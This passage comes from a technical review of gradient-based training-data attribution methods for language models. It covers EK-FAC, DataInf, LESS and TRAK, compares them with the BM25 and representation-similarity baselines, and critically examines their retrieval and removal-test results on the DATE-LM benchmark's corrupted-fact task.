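EK-FAC makes several simplifications to shrink the problem. It replaces the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix, a common approximation that never has negative curvature, and ignores interactions between layers, so each layer has its own block. Within a layer, it assumes that the input vectors a are uncorrelated with the output gradients d. Two smaller matrices can then replace the block. A holds the average products of pairs of entries in a, and D holds the same for d. For the thin LoRA matrix, A is 2,048 by 2,048 and D is 8 by 8, so together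 they have 4.2 million entries, compared with 268 million in the full block.

Inverting A and D separately is much easier than inverting the block. In the basic version, called K-FAC, each pair of tokens contributes

(a_t · A⁻¹ a_s) × (d_t · D⁻¹ d_s)

to the score. Features that occur in many training examples have large entries in A, so the inverse gives them less weight, much as BM25 gives less weight to common words. EK-FAC adds a correction. It finds the main directions of A and D, and then measures the curvature along each combination of them instead of assuming that it is the product of the two separate values.

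DataInf approximates the curvature as an average of one simple matrix per training example. The correct procedure is to average these matrices and then invert the result. DataInf instead inverts each matrix and averages the inverses, which is easier but gives a different answer. With curvatures of 1 and 4, for example, the inverse of the average is 1/2.5 = 0.4, but the average of the inverses is (1 + 0.25)/2 = 0.625.

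The advantage is that each of these inverses has a simple formula. Within a layer, DataInf's score is proportional to

g_q · g_z − (1/N) Σ (g_q · g_i)(g_i · g_z) / (λ + |g_i|²),

where the sum covers all N training examples i. This is Grad-Dot's score minus a correction, and computing it takes only dot products. The correction is large if many training examples have gradients similar to both the query's and z's. In DATE-LM, most examples have nothing to do with any particular query, so it is probably small. That would explain why DataInf's scores on corrupted facts are within about 0.01 of Grad-Dot's.

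### LESS

Grad-Dot doesn't account for how AdamW, the optimizer most researchers use to train language models, rescales the gradient before each step. For every parameter, AdamW keeps a running average m of past gradients and a running average v of their squares. It moves the parameter in proportion to m/√v, so a parameter with consistently large gradients doesn't move much further than the others.

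LESS takes it into account by computing the direction in which the optimizer would move if z's gradient came next. In the version that Liu and colleagues give, the two averages become

m_z = β₁m + (1 − β₁) g_z

v_z = β₂v + (1 − β₂) g_z²,

where β₁ and β₂ set how slowly the averages change. Apart from a small correction for the early steps of training, the direction is m_z/√v_z. LESS scores the example by the cosine between this direction and the query's ordinary gradient. Jiao and colleagues mention only the correction for squared gradients, so their version may leave out the running average m.

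In the two-parameter model, suppose past gradients were typically 4 for the first parameter and 1 for the second. Without m, the rescaled gradients are (0.15, 0.5) for the supporting example and (1.25, −1) for the outlier. Their cosines with the query's gradient are 0.88 and 0.11, a wider gap than under Grad-Sim. Here the rescaling acts like a rough inverse Hessian that treats each parameter separately.

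LESS also compresses the gradients with a random projection, which multiplies each gradient by a fixed matrix of random numbers to get a much shorter list. In DATE-LM's factual task, each list has 8,192 numbers, so the lists for all 5,473 training examples fit in about 180 megabytes at four bytes per number. Dot products between the lists are correct on average, but the typical error in a cosine is about 1/√8,192, or 0.01, so examples whose true cosines differ by less than that may be ranked in the wrong order. The rescaling has to come before the projection because the projection mixes the parameters together.

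### TRAK

TRAK, which DATE-LM doesn't test, also uses random projections but replaces the loss with the log-odds of the answer,

f = log(p / (1 − p)).

The gradient of the loss is −(1 − p) times the gradient of the log-odds f. As p approaches 1, the loss gradient vanishes, but the gradient of f need not shrink.

TRAK then treats the trained model as a simple classifier whose inputs are the projected log-odds gradients. For this kind of classifier, the influence function is a reasonable approximation and the matrix to invert is small. If φ_z is the projected gradient of example z and Φ is the table of these gradients for the whole training set, the score is

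φ_q · (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φ_z × (1 − p_z).

With a projection to 8,192 numbers, ΦᵀΦ would have 67 million entries regardless of model size. On DATE-LM's 5,473 examples, TRAK would need a smaller projection or damping, because ΦᵀΦ has no inverse when there are fewer examples than dimensions. TRAK averages its results over several separately trained models to reduce noise.

Using log-odds doesn't fully solve saturation. The score still includes 1 − p_z, so an example that the model has memorized gets a low score. For a query with a one-token answer, switching to log-odds only multiplies the query's gradient by a constant, which doesn't change the ranking of the training examples.

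### Settings and running costs in DATE-LM

Jiao and colleagues compute gradients at one checkpoint for Grad-Sim and LESS. The original LESS used three checkpoints, which takes three times as much computation. The table shows the running times for factual attribution, in hours on one A6000 GPU.

| Method | Pythia-1B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-Dot | 0.3 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Grad-Sim | 0.3 | 0.5 | 3 |
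| LESS | 0.3 | 0.5 | 3 |
| DataInf | 0.5 | 1.25 | not run |
| EK-FAC | 0.75 | 5 | not run |

Fine-tuning one of the smaller models on this training set probably takes about two hours. On Llama-3.2-1B, Grad-Dot would therefore take about a quarter as long as one retraining run, and EK-FAC more than twice as long. Jiao and colleagues don't explain why EK-FAC takes nearly seven times as long on Llama-3.2-1B as on Pythia-1B, a model of about the same size.

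DATE-LM left DataInf and EK-FAC out of its 8B tests because neither would scale to that size in its setup, so it has no results for either method on the model where the corruption worked best.

### Faster software and stored gradients

Two software libraries from 2026 suggest that this gap is due to implementation. *dattri-LLM* ran EK-FAC on models with up to 110 billion parameters, using four H200 GPUs. Each second, it processed about 84 training sequences of 512 tokens with a 7B model, and 5.6 with the 110B model. Even at the slower rate, 5,473 sequences would take about 16 minutes. An H200 is much more powerful than an A6000, but when the library handled one sequence at a time, EK-FAC on the 7B model needed only 28.5 gigabytes of memory, which would fit on an A6000.

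Part of the saving comes from storing the vectors a and d for each token instead of the full gradient. For a weight matrix with m rows and n columns and a text of T tokens, this takes T(m + n) numbers instead of mn. For a 2,048 by 2,048 matrix, a ten-token text needs about 41,000 numbers instead of 4.2 million. This would not help much in DATE-LM, where the LoRA matrices are so thin that the full gradient takes fewer numbers for texts longer than about eight tokens. The library estimates the resources both options need for each layer and uses the one that needs fewer.

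The rest of the saving in EK-FAC comes from compression. *dattri-LLM* projects a and d to 64 numbers each before it estimates the curvature, so A and D are 64 by 64. Compression makes the scores less exact. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that not all the libraries they compare support it, so the average speedup they report, 3.2 times over the fastest competing library, reflects differences in supported features as well as faster code.

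The Bergson library (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) can save the training gradients to disk. Computing these gradients is most of the work. After saving them, a researcher can trace a new answer by computing its gradient and searching the store. For very large stores, Bergson can use an approximate search that doesn't compare the query with every example. With LoRA, it stores only the gradients of the added matrices, which are orders of magnitude smaller than full gradients.

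Bergson also includes the first public code for several methods that follow the training run step by step. Quirke and colleagues recommend using the method that accounts for training most fully within the available budget. The step-by-step methods need checkpoints saved during training. Companies often don't publish these for their pretrained models, but anyone who fine-tunes a model can save them.

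### How faithful are the scores?

Deng and colleagues tested how well gradient-based methods predict the effect of removing data. They removed an example from a single training step, left the rest of the run unchanged, and recorded how the loss on another example changed. They then compared the predicted and actual effects by rank correlation, which is 1 if both put the examples in the same order and around 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

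The methods they studied take the example's gradient at the step that used it and multiply it by I − ηH for every later step, where I is the identity matrix. This is the same calculation used for the table of short and long runs, but with the curvature measured during training. Most such methods assume ordinary gradient steps, even for models trained with AdamW. Deng and colleagues found that this mismatch was a major source of error and developed a corrected version, AdamW-influence.

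For GPT-2 with a learning rate of 0.00001, the correction raised the correlation from 0.48 to 0.84. For Llama-3.2-1B, it rose from 0.33 to 0.67 at a learning rate of 0.0000005, but only from 0.16 to 0.28 at 0.000006. The remaining error grew with the learning rate and with the number of steps after the example's removal. DATE-LM uses a learning rate of 0.00001 and thousands of steps, so the correction may work poorly there, although DATE-LM trains only small LoRA matrices and its models may behave differently.

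Liu and colleagues ran a similar test on three models, which they trained for 16 steps on 512 sequences. They removed 50 of the sequences one at a time and measured the effect on 64 queries. The table shows each method's rank correlation and the time it took to score all the queries. To save memory, this version of AdamW-influence uses only a random sample of each layer's gradient.

| Method | GPT-2 | Qwen2.5-1.5B | OLMo-3-7B |
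|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW-influence, sampled | 0.76 (28 s) | 0.64 (103 s) | 0.63 (170 s) |
| EK-FAC | 0.66 (17 s) | 0.43 (447 s) | 0.40 (3,444 s) |
| EK-FAC, compressed | 0.70 (15 s) | 0.42 (50 s) | 0.30 (126 s) |

On the two larger models, AdamW-influence was more accurate and faster than uncompressed EK-FAC. Three of the five people who made this comparison also developed AdamW-influence, so an independent test would be useful. A 16-step run also favors methods that follow the training run, because their errors have little time to build up.

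In a harder test, Quirke and colleagues retrained GPT-2 400 times on different subsets of its fine-tuning data and checked whether the summed scores of the omitted examples predicted the change in loss. EK-FAC had a rank correlation of only 0.26. MAGIC, which computes the exact derivative of the query's loss through the entire training run, reached 0.98. These results suggest that the main weakness is the approximations, and that accounting for the full training run would nearly solve the problem.

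Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, found that MAGIC's scores are unreliable over a long training run. They trained small language models from scratch on web text and arithmetic. After 30,518 steps, the values in MAGIC's calculations had grown so large that 45% of the scores were no longer valid numbers. Limiting this growth produced valid scores, but their correlation with retraining was only about 0.2, close to chance. Over windows of 100 steps in the larger model, the correlation was between 0.86 and 0.99. In one test on the smaller model, it fell to −0.08 over a window of 400 steps, though the researchers had also changed the batch size.

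They also tested Grad-Dot at a single checkpoint, as DATE-LM does, and found that its scores had almost no correlation with the results of retraining, even over the short windows where MAGIC did well. Early training from scratch changes a model much faster than LoRA fine-tuning does, so Grad-Dot may do better on DATE-LM's models. None of the four 2026 papers reports a comparable retraining test of Grad-Sim, LESS or DataInf.

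Researchers also disagree about what a score should predict. Deng and colleagues measure an example's effect in one particular run, with everything else held fixed. Lee and colleagues found that such effects hardly carry over to other runs. When they changed the random seed, the batch size or the optimizer, the new ranking of the same blocks of text had a correlation of at most 0.09 with the old one. Even a perfectly accurate score for one run may therefore be of little use to an engineer who plans to delete examples and retrain with a new seed. *LoRIF* avoids this problem by averaging over 50 seeds, but this takes much more compute.

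Rankings were more consistent across runs for types of examples than for individual blocks. Worked arithmetic problems were repeatedly overrepresented among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks. When Lee and colleagues removed all the worked problems, the model solved none of the 200 test problems, compared with 148 after they removed the same number of random blocks. DATE-LM also labels examples by type, so a method could score well without identifying which of the corrupted examples about Italy mattered most for the Ferrero query.

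## Which methods recover the corrupted examples?

Jiao and colleagues tested seven methods on corrupted facts. Grad-Sim, which compares gradients by their cosine similarity, was the most reliable. Its recall was the highest, or within 0.01 of the highest, on all three models. The table gives each method's Recall@50 on the three models, followed by its MRR.

| Method | Recall@50, Pythia-1B | Recall@50, Llama-3.2-1B | Recall@50, Llama-3.1-8B | MRR, Pythia-1B | MRR, Llama-3.2-1B | MRR, Llama-3.1-8B |
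|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.305 | 0.236 | 0.313 | 0.771 | 0.683 | 0.826 |
| Rep-Sim | 0.376 | 0.552 | 0.625 | 0.790 | 0.758 | 0.965 |
| Grad-Dot | 0.466 | 0.465 | 0.226 | 0.768 | 0.786 | 0.303 |
| Grad-Sim | 0.493 | 0.584 | 0.626 | 0.836 | 0.839 | 0.970 |
| LESS | 0.500 | 0.573 | 0.491 | 0.772 | 0.807 | 0.991 |
| DataInf | 0.472 | 0.475 | not run | 0.765 | 0.785 | not run |
| EK-FAC | 0.465 | 0.485 | not run | 0.766 | 0.881 | not run |

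Under the most likely definition, a query has an average of 62 supporting examples. For a query with that many, a Recall@50 of 0.626 means that about 39 of the 50 highest-ranked examples were supporting ones. BM25 found between 15 and 19.

BM25 was much better at finding one supporting example than at finding most of them. Its MRR of 0.68 to 0.83 means that the highest-ranked supporting example was usually first or second in the list. On Pythia-1B, BM25 had a slightly higher MRR than Grad-Dot, DataInf and EK-FAC, although each of those methods found about 50% more supporting examples in the top 50. An engineer who needs only one suspicious example to start an investigation would lose little by using BM25 on that model.

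BM25's recall on every model was below 0.40, the recall expected of a method that finds the right entity but can't tell corrupted examples from correct ones. This is probably because many of BM25's matches share only the query's template.

### Do attribution methods beat the baselines?

Jiao and colleagues write that data attribution "consistently outperforms baselines", including BM25 and Rep-Sim. The table has 13 results for gradient-based methods, five for each of the smaller models and three for the 8B model. The number that beat each baseline on the same model is as follows:

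| Baseline | Higher Recall@50 | Higher MRR |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 12 of 13 | 9 of 13 |
| Rep-Sim | 8 of 13 | 8 of 13 |

The claim holds for recall compared with BM25, with one exception. On the 8B model, Grad-Dot found fewer supporting examples than BM25 (recall of 0.226 against 0.313) and usually ranked the first one much lower.

The claim doesn't hold against Rep-Sim, which had higher recall than Grad-Dot, DataInf and EK-FAC on Llama-3.2-1B. On the 8B model, Rep-Sim had higher recall than LESS and nearly three times the recall of Grad-Dot. Only Grad-Sim beat both baselines on every model and both measures, but its lead over Rep-Sim on the 8B model was 0.001 in recall and 0.005 in MRR. Rep-Sim also takes less computation.

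All five gradient-based methods had clearly higher recall than Rep-Sim on Pythia-1B, but the model may only rarely give the planted answer to some of the 66 queries that *Counterfact* lists for it.

Such queries could put Rep-Sim at a disadvantage. Gradient-based methods compute the query's loss on the planted answer, so they search for that answer's sources even if the model would give a different answer. If Rep-Sim's vectors come from the prompt alone, it finds examples that lead to predictions similar to the model's own. For a prompt that Pythia-1B usually completes correctly, those would tend to be the correct examples. Jiao and colleagues don't describe Rep-Sim in enough detail to show whether this happened.

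### Cosines and dot products

Grad-Sim differs from Grad-Dot only in using a cosine instead of a dot product. The gain in recall from using the cosine was negligible on Pythia-1B (0.027), moderate on Llama-3.2-1B (0.119) and very large on the 8B model (0.400).

Jiao and colleagues conclude more broadly that methods based on similarity outperform methods based on dot products. The recall scores of Grad-Sim and LESS support this on every model, but Rep-Sim, which uses cosine similarity, had lower recall on Pythia-1B than all three dot-product methods. EK-FAC, which uses a dot product, also had the highest MRR on Llama-3.2-1B. Grad-Dot was the only dot-product method they ran on the 8B model, so DataInf and EK-FAC might not fail there as it did.

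DATE-LM's search for unsafe examples gives some independent support. Averaged over three data sets, Grad-Sim scored higher than Grad-Dot on all three models, both with and without safe examples that resembled the unsafe ones. Without those safe examples, Grad-Dot averaged 0.522 and 0.550 on the smaller models and 0.371 on the 8B model, though on one data set, ToxicChat, it did better than Grad-Sim on the 8B model.

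Memorization could explain why Grad-Dot fails on the largest model, which trained for more steps than the others and has more capacity to memorize. Memorized examples have short gradients, so an irrelevant example that the model hasn't learned could have as large a dot product with the query as a memorized example does, even if its cosine similarity is much lower. A few unlearned examples would then rank near the top for many different queries, pushing the supporting examples down. Grad-Sim would be unaffected because it ignores gradient length.

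On the 8B model, LESS had an MRR of 0.991, so it ranked a wrong example first for at most two of the 115 queries, but its recall was 0.135 below Grad-Sim's. The random projection in LESS adds a small error to every cosine similarity, which would matter most further down the ranking, where scores are closer together. However, LESS matched Grad-Sim's recall on the smaller models with the same projection size, so the projection is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

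### How close are the scores to the maximum?

The maximum Recall@50 would be 0.81 if every entity had 62 corrupted examples, but it is probably lower because entities are unlikely to all have the same number.

Suppose that half of the 20 entities have 94 corrupted examples each and the other half have 30. The average is still 62. A perfect ranking scores 50/94, or 0.53, on a query from a large group and 1 on a query from a small one. The large groups also supply about three quarters of the held-out prompts, because DATE-LM holds out 10% of each entity's prompts. The average maximum is therefore

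(94 × 0.53 + 30 × 1) / (94 + 30) ≈ 0.65.

In general, if the queries are in proportion to group size, the maximum is

Σ min(nᵢ, 50) / Σ nᵢ,

where nᵢ is the number of corrupted examples for entity i. With about 1,240 corrupted examples and 20 entities, this can't exceed 0.81, and it falls below that as soon as any group has fewer than 50 examples. The actual queries are only the prompts that a model completed with the planted answer. If a model made most of these errors on entities with few examples, the maximum could be higher.

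The overall maximum also depends on which examples count as supporting. If DATE-LM counts every corrupted example with the query's answer, whatever its true entity, queries with the shared answers (Canada, Rome and Microsoft) have about 124 supporting examples and the overall maximum is at most 0.69.

Grad-Sim's recall on the 8B model is therefore 78% of the maximum under the stricter definition with equal groups, and 91% under the looser one. With unequal groups, it could be closer still. Grad-Sim and Rep-Sim may both have almost reached the maximum, which would explain why their scores are nearly the same (0.626 and 0.625) although they compare different quantities. If so, the benchmark can't show which method is better on that model. The Recall@N measure that Yu and colleagues use would remove this problem.

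### How much of the difference is chance?

Jiao and colleagues report no error bars for these scores. The number of queries is small, and queries about the same entity aren't independent. For n queries spread evenly over 20 entities, the effective number of independent queries is

n / (1 + ρ(n/20 − 1)),

where ρ is the correlation between the scores of two queries about the same entity.

A rough calculation takes ρ = 0.5 and assumes that a method's recall has a standard deviation of 0.2 across queries. Comparisons between two methods are somewhat more precise because both face the same queries, so the calculation uses 0.15 for the difference. All three numbers are guesses. They give the following 95% margins:

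| Model | Queries | Effective queries | Margin for one method's recall | Margin for a difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 66 | 31 | ±0.07 | ±0.05 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 36 | 26 | ±0.08 | ±0.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 115 | 34 | ±0.07 | ±0.05 |

The 8B model has more than three times as many queries as Llama-3.2-1B, but its margins are only slightly narrower because extra queries about the same 20 entities add little information. If most of the queries came from a few entities, all the margins would be wider.

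Grad-Sim beats BM25 on every model, and Grad-Dot on the two Llama models, by much more than these margins. Grad-Dot, DataInf and EK-FAC differ by at most 0.02, which is too little to rank them. Of the 13 gradient-based results, five are clearly better than Rep-Sim's (all on Pythia-1B), five are clearly worse (all on the Llama models) and three are ties.

MRR is even less precise because it depends only on the rank of the first supporting example for each query. EK-FAC's MRR on Llama-3.2-1B was 0.042 higher than Grad-Sim's, the largest lead of any method over Grad-Sim on that measure. With 36 queries, moving the first supporting example from second place to first in three of them would make the same difference.

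The margins account only for the choice of queries. Jiao and colleagues drew the 20 entities once and used one fine-tuned version of each model. A different set of entities, or another training run, might change the scores by more than these margins.

### Would matching the answer do as well?

Jiao and colleagues report no results for a same-answer control. On FTRACE, this control scored far below every method. It should do much better on corrupted facts, because each false answer appears mostly in the examples that a method has to find.

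We can estimate the control's score from the recipe if we assume that the groups are equal in size, that no irrelevant facts have the same answer, and that an example counts as supporting only when both the true entity and the false answer match. For 12 of the 20 entities, only the supporting examples have the query's answer, so the control's top 50 are all correct. Its recall is 0.81 and its MRR is 1. For the other eight, only half of the examples with that answer are supporting, so its recall is 0.40 and its MRR is about 0.69. Across all 20 entities, recall averages 0.65 and MRR averages 0.88.

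The control would have higher recall than any method in DATE-LM, even though it never uses the model. Its score would fall if the 3,000 irrelevant facts also contained the false answers, and some probably do, since "English" and "piano" are common answers. The table shows how far the score would fall if every false answer appeared equally often.

| Irrelevant facts with each false answer | Recall@50 | MRR |
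|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.65 | 0.88 |
| 20 | 0.51 | 0.78 |
| 60 | 0.36 | 0.64 |

If each answer had 20 such facts, the control would score about as well as Grad-Dot, LESS, DataInf and EK-FAC do on Pythia-1B. With 60, it would score below nearly all the gradient-based methods.

A method that only matches answers could come close to the MRR of 0.97 to 0.99 reported on the 8B model, depending on the definition of a supporting example. If any corrupted example with the query's answer counts, and no irrelevant facts share that answer, the control's MRR rises to 0.97 and its recall stays at 0.65. Grad-Sim and Rep-Sim have almost exactly these scores on the 8B model. This may be a coincidence, since the calculation uses equal groups, but the published results can't rule out that both methods are mostly matching answers.

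Experiments indicate that gradients depend strongly on the form of an answer. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2026) compared gradients in eight models, using questions from five benchmarks with each benchmark's answers written in seven formats, such as true or false, a choice of four letters, or structured text. After a correction for noise, the average cosine between gradients was about 0.4 for different benchmarks in the same kind of format, and near zero for the same benchmark in two different kinds of format.

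This effect can't account for the scores on corrupted facts, because every example there is a short sentence completion. DATE-LM controls for the broad format of an answer but not for the answer itself. Kim and colleagues tried to exclude the effect of shared answer words by leaving out the parameters that turn tokens into vectors and vectors into predictions. This removes the most direct source of similarity, but some may remain because the model's error on the answer also affects the gradients in all the other layers. Kim and colleagues recommend testing gradient-based methods against baselines that control for format, and a same-answer control would serve a similar purpose in DATE-LM.

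Yu and colleagues found that how much the answer contributes to a document's score depends on the loss. Some of their invented facts are rules for sending objects to a particular queue. With the ordinary loss, the tokens that contributed most to a document's score were often object names. When they computed gradients from the log-odds instead, the largest contributions came from words that matched the query's answer, and one supporting document rose from 1,499th place out of 1,500 to 12th. DATE-LM uses the ordinary loss, but its examples are much shorter than these documents, so the answer makes up a larger part of the text.

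A good measure of influence should give some credit to examples that match the answer, because training on sentences that end in "Canada" makes a model more likely to say "Canada". But a rule that only matches the answer can't explain why the model said "Canada" about Ferrero and not about a German scientist. If a simple text filter finds the same examples, computing gradients has no practical advantage on this task.

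The eight entities whose false answers also appear elsewhere offer a better test. For the Ferrero query, a method that detects the substitution should rank the corrupted Italian examples above the corrupted Australian ones, even though both end in "Canada". The same-answer control would rank these examples in random order. For a query with the false answer "quarterback", a method should rank the corrupted examples about goaltenders above the correct ones about quarterbacks. Jiao and colleagues report only averages over all queries, but anyone could calculate separate scores from the published data and models.

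### Results since the original paper

Other researchers can submit scores to DATE-LM's public leaderboard, but in July 2026 all 19 of its factual attribution results came from the original paper. The best were Grad-Sim's Recall@50 of 0.626 and LESS's MRR of 0.991, both on the 8B model.

The leaderboard ranks results by the average of Recall@50 and MRR. Grad-Sim is first with 0.798 and Rep-Sim is second with 0.795, both on the 8B model. By default, the list mixes results from different models. For example, EK-FAC on Llama-3.2-1B is one place above Grad-Sim on Pythia-1B, but the two were tested on different queries, and Grad-Sim had higher recall than EK-FAC on both models. A filter for model size separates out the 8B results but still groups the two smaller models together.

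Some newer work tests factual attribution on other data. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* traces whole sentences that a model wrote about subjects from Wikipedia, on the grounds that short handwritten prompts are less realistic. Yu and colleagues cite DATE-LM, where BM25 does worse than gradient-based methods, but they chose FTRACE-TREx for their own test on outside data.

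Their switch to log-odds gradients would be worth trying on the 8B model. If memorization explains Grad-Dot's low score, this change should close much of its gap with Grad-Sim.

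## Do the highest-ranked examples cause the answer?

Recall@50 and MRR measure how well a method finds the examples that a benchmark's designers expected to matter. A removal test checks whether the examples it finds affect the model's answers. Jiao and colleagues ran one on the corrupted facts. For each method, they deleted the ten highest-ranked training examples per entity, fine-tuned the model again on the rest, and gave it the same queries five times. The table shows the share of answers that were still the planted false ones. A lower share suggests that the method picked more influential examples.

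| Method | Pythia-1B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-Sim | 12.7% | 10.2% | 1.0% |
| LESS | 12.4% | 14.8% | 23.0% |
| EK-FAC | 15.5% | 14.8% | not run |
| DataInf | 15.5% | 19.4% | not run |
| Grad-Dot | 17.0% | 24.1% | 32.5% |
| Rep-Sim | 13.3% | 28.3% | 20.2% |
| BM25 | 17.9% | 22.2% | 27.3% |

Grad-Sim has the lowest rate on both Llama models and almost the same rate as LESS on Pythia-1B. On the 8B model, a rate of 1.0% means about 6 planted answers in 575 attempts (115 queries, each run five times). Jiao and colleagues conclude that attribution methods identify the training data most responsible for the false answers.

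### How much of the drop comes from the deleted examples?

DATE-LM's queries are prompts that the original model always completed with the planted answer, so the rate of planted answers would fall from 100% after retraining even if nobody deleted any examples. The model probably favored some of the false answers only slightly, and a second training run on the same data would get some of those right. Deletion therefore probably doesn't account for all of the apparent fall to between 1% and 33%.

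Two controls would measure this effect: retraining on the full data, and retraining without ten random examples per entity. Jiao and colleagues report neither.

The models' overall false-answer rates give a rough estimate of how often a model would still give the planted answers after plain retraining. If a second run's mistakes were independent of the first run's, the second model would give planted answers to the queries as often as to other held-out prompts, which is 13.6% of the time for Llama-3.2-1B and 43.6% for the 8B model. The true rates should be higher, because some prompts are probably error-prone in every run.

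On Llama-3.2-1B, only Grad-Sim's rate is below 13.6%, so the other methods' deletions may have had no effect on that model. On the 8B model, all five rates are below 43.6%, which is better evidence that the deletions had an effect.

Pythia-1B may not have started at 100%, because its reported false-answer rate is too low for it to have given the planted answer to all 66 queries. If that rate is right, it did so for at most 38% of them, and the fall to between 12% and 18% is much smaller than a fall from 100%.

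Grad-Dot's result on the 8B model also suggests that retraining accounts for much of the drop. Only about 14 of its top 50 examples were supporting examples. If the proportion was the same in its top ten, deleting those ten removed about three of the 62 corrupted examples for an average entity, yet two thirds of the planted answers disappeared. Either the other seven examples influenced the answers in a way the labels don't capture, or many of those answers would have changed even without the deletion.

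Even if all ten of the highest-ranked examples are corrupted, deleting them leaves 52 of the 62 corrupted examples, against 62 correct ones. In the simplified model where the probability of "Canada" equals its share of the Italian examples, the deletion lowers that probability from 0.50 to 0.46. It is surprising that such a small change could almost eliminate the false answers.

One possible explanation is that the test counts answers, so a small shift in probability can flip an answer if the model was nearly undecided. The ten examples closest to a query may also matter far more than the other 52. Or the researchers may have deleted more than ten. They don't explain how they combined the rankings of several queries about the same entity. If they deleted the top ten for each query, an entity with six queries could have lost up to 60 examples, nearly all of its corrupted ones.

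Reporting the probability of the planted answer before and after the deletion would help distinguish between these explanations. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* uses a similar measure in its removal test, which is how much the loss on a passage rises.

### Comparing the methods

The differences between methods are more informative than the size of the drop, because every method was tested on the same queries and benefited equally from how those queries were chosen. Of the 13 results for gradient-based methods, 11 are better than BM25's on the same model and eight are better than Rep-Sim's. Grad-Sim is the only method that beat both baselines on all three models, though it beat Rep-Sim on Pythia-1B by just two answers out of 330.

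Grad-Sim and Rep-Sim had almost identical retrieval scores on the 8B model, but after the deletions the model gave the planted answer 1% of the time with Grad-Sim and 20% with Rep-Sim. Recall@50 ignores the order of the examples within the top 50, so Grad-Sim may have ranked the most influential ones first. If so, gradients contain information about influence that is missing from the model's representations and can't be detected with the benchmark's labels.

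As far as the paper shows, this finding depends on one retrained model per method. The five runs repeat only the answering, so they don't measure how much the result would vary between retrainings.

Jiao and colleagues also claim that retrieval scores and removal results agree on the corrupted facts. The published figures mostly support this. The rank correlation between a method's Recall@50 and how far it lowered the false-answer rate is 0.72 for Pythia-1B, 0.58 for Llama-3.2-1B and 1 for the 8B model. These correlations are imprecise because they cover only five to seven methods per model. The largest exception is Rep-Sim on Llama-3.2-1B, which had the third-highest recall and the worst removal result.

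### Removal tests on true facts

On true facts, retrieval and removal can give opposite rankings, as *TRAK* reported in 2023 using FTRACE-TREx. The researchers chose 50 facts that mT5-small got wrong before fine-tuning and right afterwards. They made three reduced versions of the 1.56-million-example training set and fine-tuned the pretrained model on each. The results are averages over eight models.

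| Deleted examples | Number deleted | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Top 500 for each fact, ranked by TRAK | 17,914 | 34% |
| Top 500 for each fact, ranked by BM25 | 18,146 | 10% |
| All labelled supporting examples | 10,780 | 12% |

BM25 was much better than TRAK at retrieval, with an MRR of 0.77 compared with 0.42. But deleting the examples TRAK ranked highest reduced accuracy more than three times as much as deleting those BM25 ranked highest. Even after every labelled supporting example was deleted, the models still answered 88% of the questions correctly.

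This experiment has a similar weakness to DATE-LM's. The researchers assume 100% accuracy with the full training set, because they chose facts that a fine-tuned model had answered correctly. New models trained on the full set might have missed some of those facts, and the researchers did not run a control that deleted random examples. Retraining could therefore explain some or all of the 10% and 12% falls.

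TRAK's 24-point advantage over BM25 is reasonable evidence that it found more influential examples. Both deletions removed about 18,000 examples, both sets of models were tested on the same 50 questions, and averaging over eight models reduces the role of chance. The size of the gap may depend on the setup, since Yu and colleagues found a fall of only 8% with standard TRAK scores in a similar test.

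A method could also do well by choosing examples the model needs for every question, such as ones that teach the format of an answer. The experiment measured accuracy only on the 50 facts, so it can't distinguish a general loss of ability from the loss of particular facts. However, if TRAK had chosen the same general examples for every fact, its 50 lists would have overlapped heavily. They overlapped about as much as BM25's, and each method's 25,000 choices included about 18,000 different examples.

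Jiao and colleagues found a similar reversal when they deleted the ten highest-ranked examples in their own version of FTRACE. The table compares BM25 with LESS. The model's original answers were correct, so a lower rate after retraining again suggests that the deleted examples were more influential.

| Model | Recall@50, BM25 | Recall@50, LESS | Correct answers after deletion, BM25 | Correct answers after deletion, LESS |
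|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0.780 | 0.174 | 0.493 | 0.367 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.858 | 0.165 | 0.357 | 0.304 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.866 | 0.036 | 0.393 | 0.293 |

The 8B result is the most extreme. LESS had an MRR of 0.010, so its top ten examples for a fact almost never included a sentence stating that fact. Deleting those examples still lowered the rate of correct answers by ten points more than deleting BM25's choices did.

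Jiao and colleagues interpret this as evidence that LESS finds influential examples that the labels miss. That may be right, but they don't report how many examples each method removed in total. Ten examples for each of up to 285 facts could come to 2,850, or 42% of the training set, but the total would be far lower if LESS chose the same examples for many facts. As in their other removal test, they also don't show how many correct answers would have survived retraining with no examples removed.

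### Why retrieval and removal disagree

A ranking could score well on retrieval even if deleting its first few results has little effect on the model's answer. One reason is redundancy, because the top ten can all be genuine sources and still leave enough others for the model to learn the answer. The 50 facts in the TRAK experiment had more than 200 labelled examples each, on average.

Earlier training may explain why deleting all the labelled examples had so little effect, which redundancy can't. If mT5-small was already close to producing the right answers, almost any related text may have been enough for it to produce them. The newer models in DATE-LM may have been able to produce some of the facts before fine-tuning, in which case the sentences that state those facts had little influence.

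The answer may also come from examples that don't state the fact. *TRAK* gives two ways this could happen. A model can combine separate facts, such as that the largest pyramid is in Giza and that Giza is in Egypt. It can also copy a pattern of language, so a sentence saying that a person from Bulgaria is Bulgarian could help it work out that a person from Korea is Korean. Neither kind of example counts as support in FTRACE-TREx. Some labels may also be wrong, although the researchers doubt that errors alone could account for such a large difference.

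The corrupted facts in DATE-LM avoid some of these problems, which may be why the two measures agree better there. The model had not learned the false answers before training on the corrupted examples, and the labels include examples that teach the substitution without mentioning the query's subject. Redundancy is still a problem, because dozens of examples teach each substitution.

### Testing a method on random subsets

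A removal test checks only the highest-ranked examples. *TRAK* introduced a broader test called the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which measures how well a method predicts the results of training on random subsets of the training data.

Researchers draw many random subsets of the training set, often half of it each time, and train a model on each one. For every subset, they record an output for the query, such as the log-odds of its answer. The method's prediction for subset S and query q is the sum of its scores for the examples in S:

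prediction(S, q) = Σ score(z, q), summed over the examples z in S.

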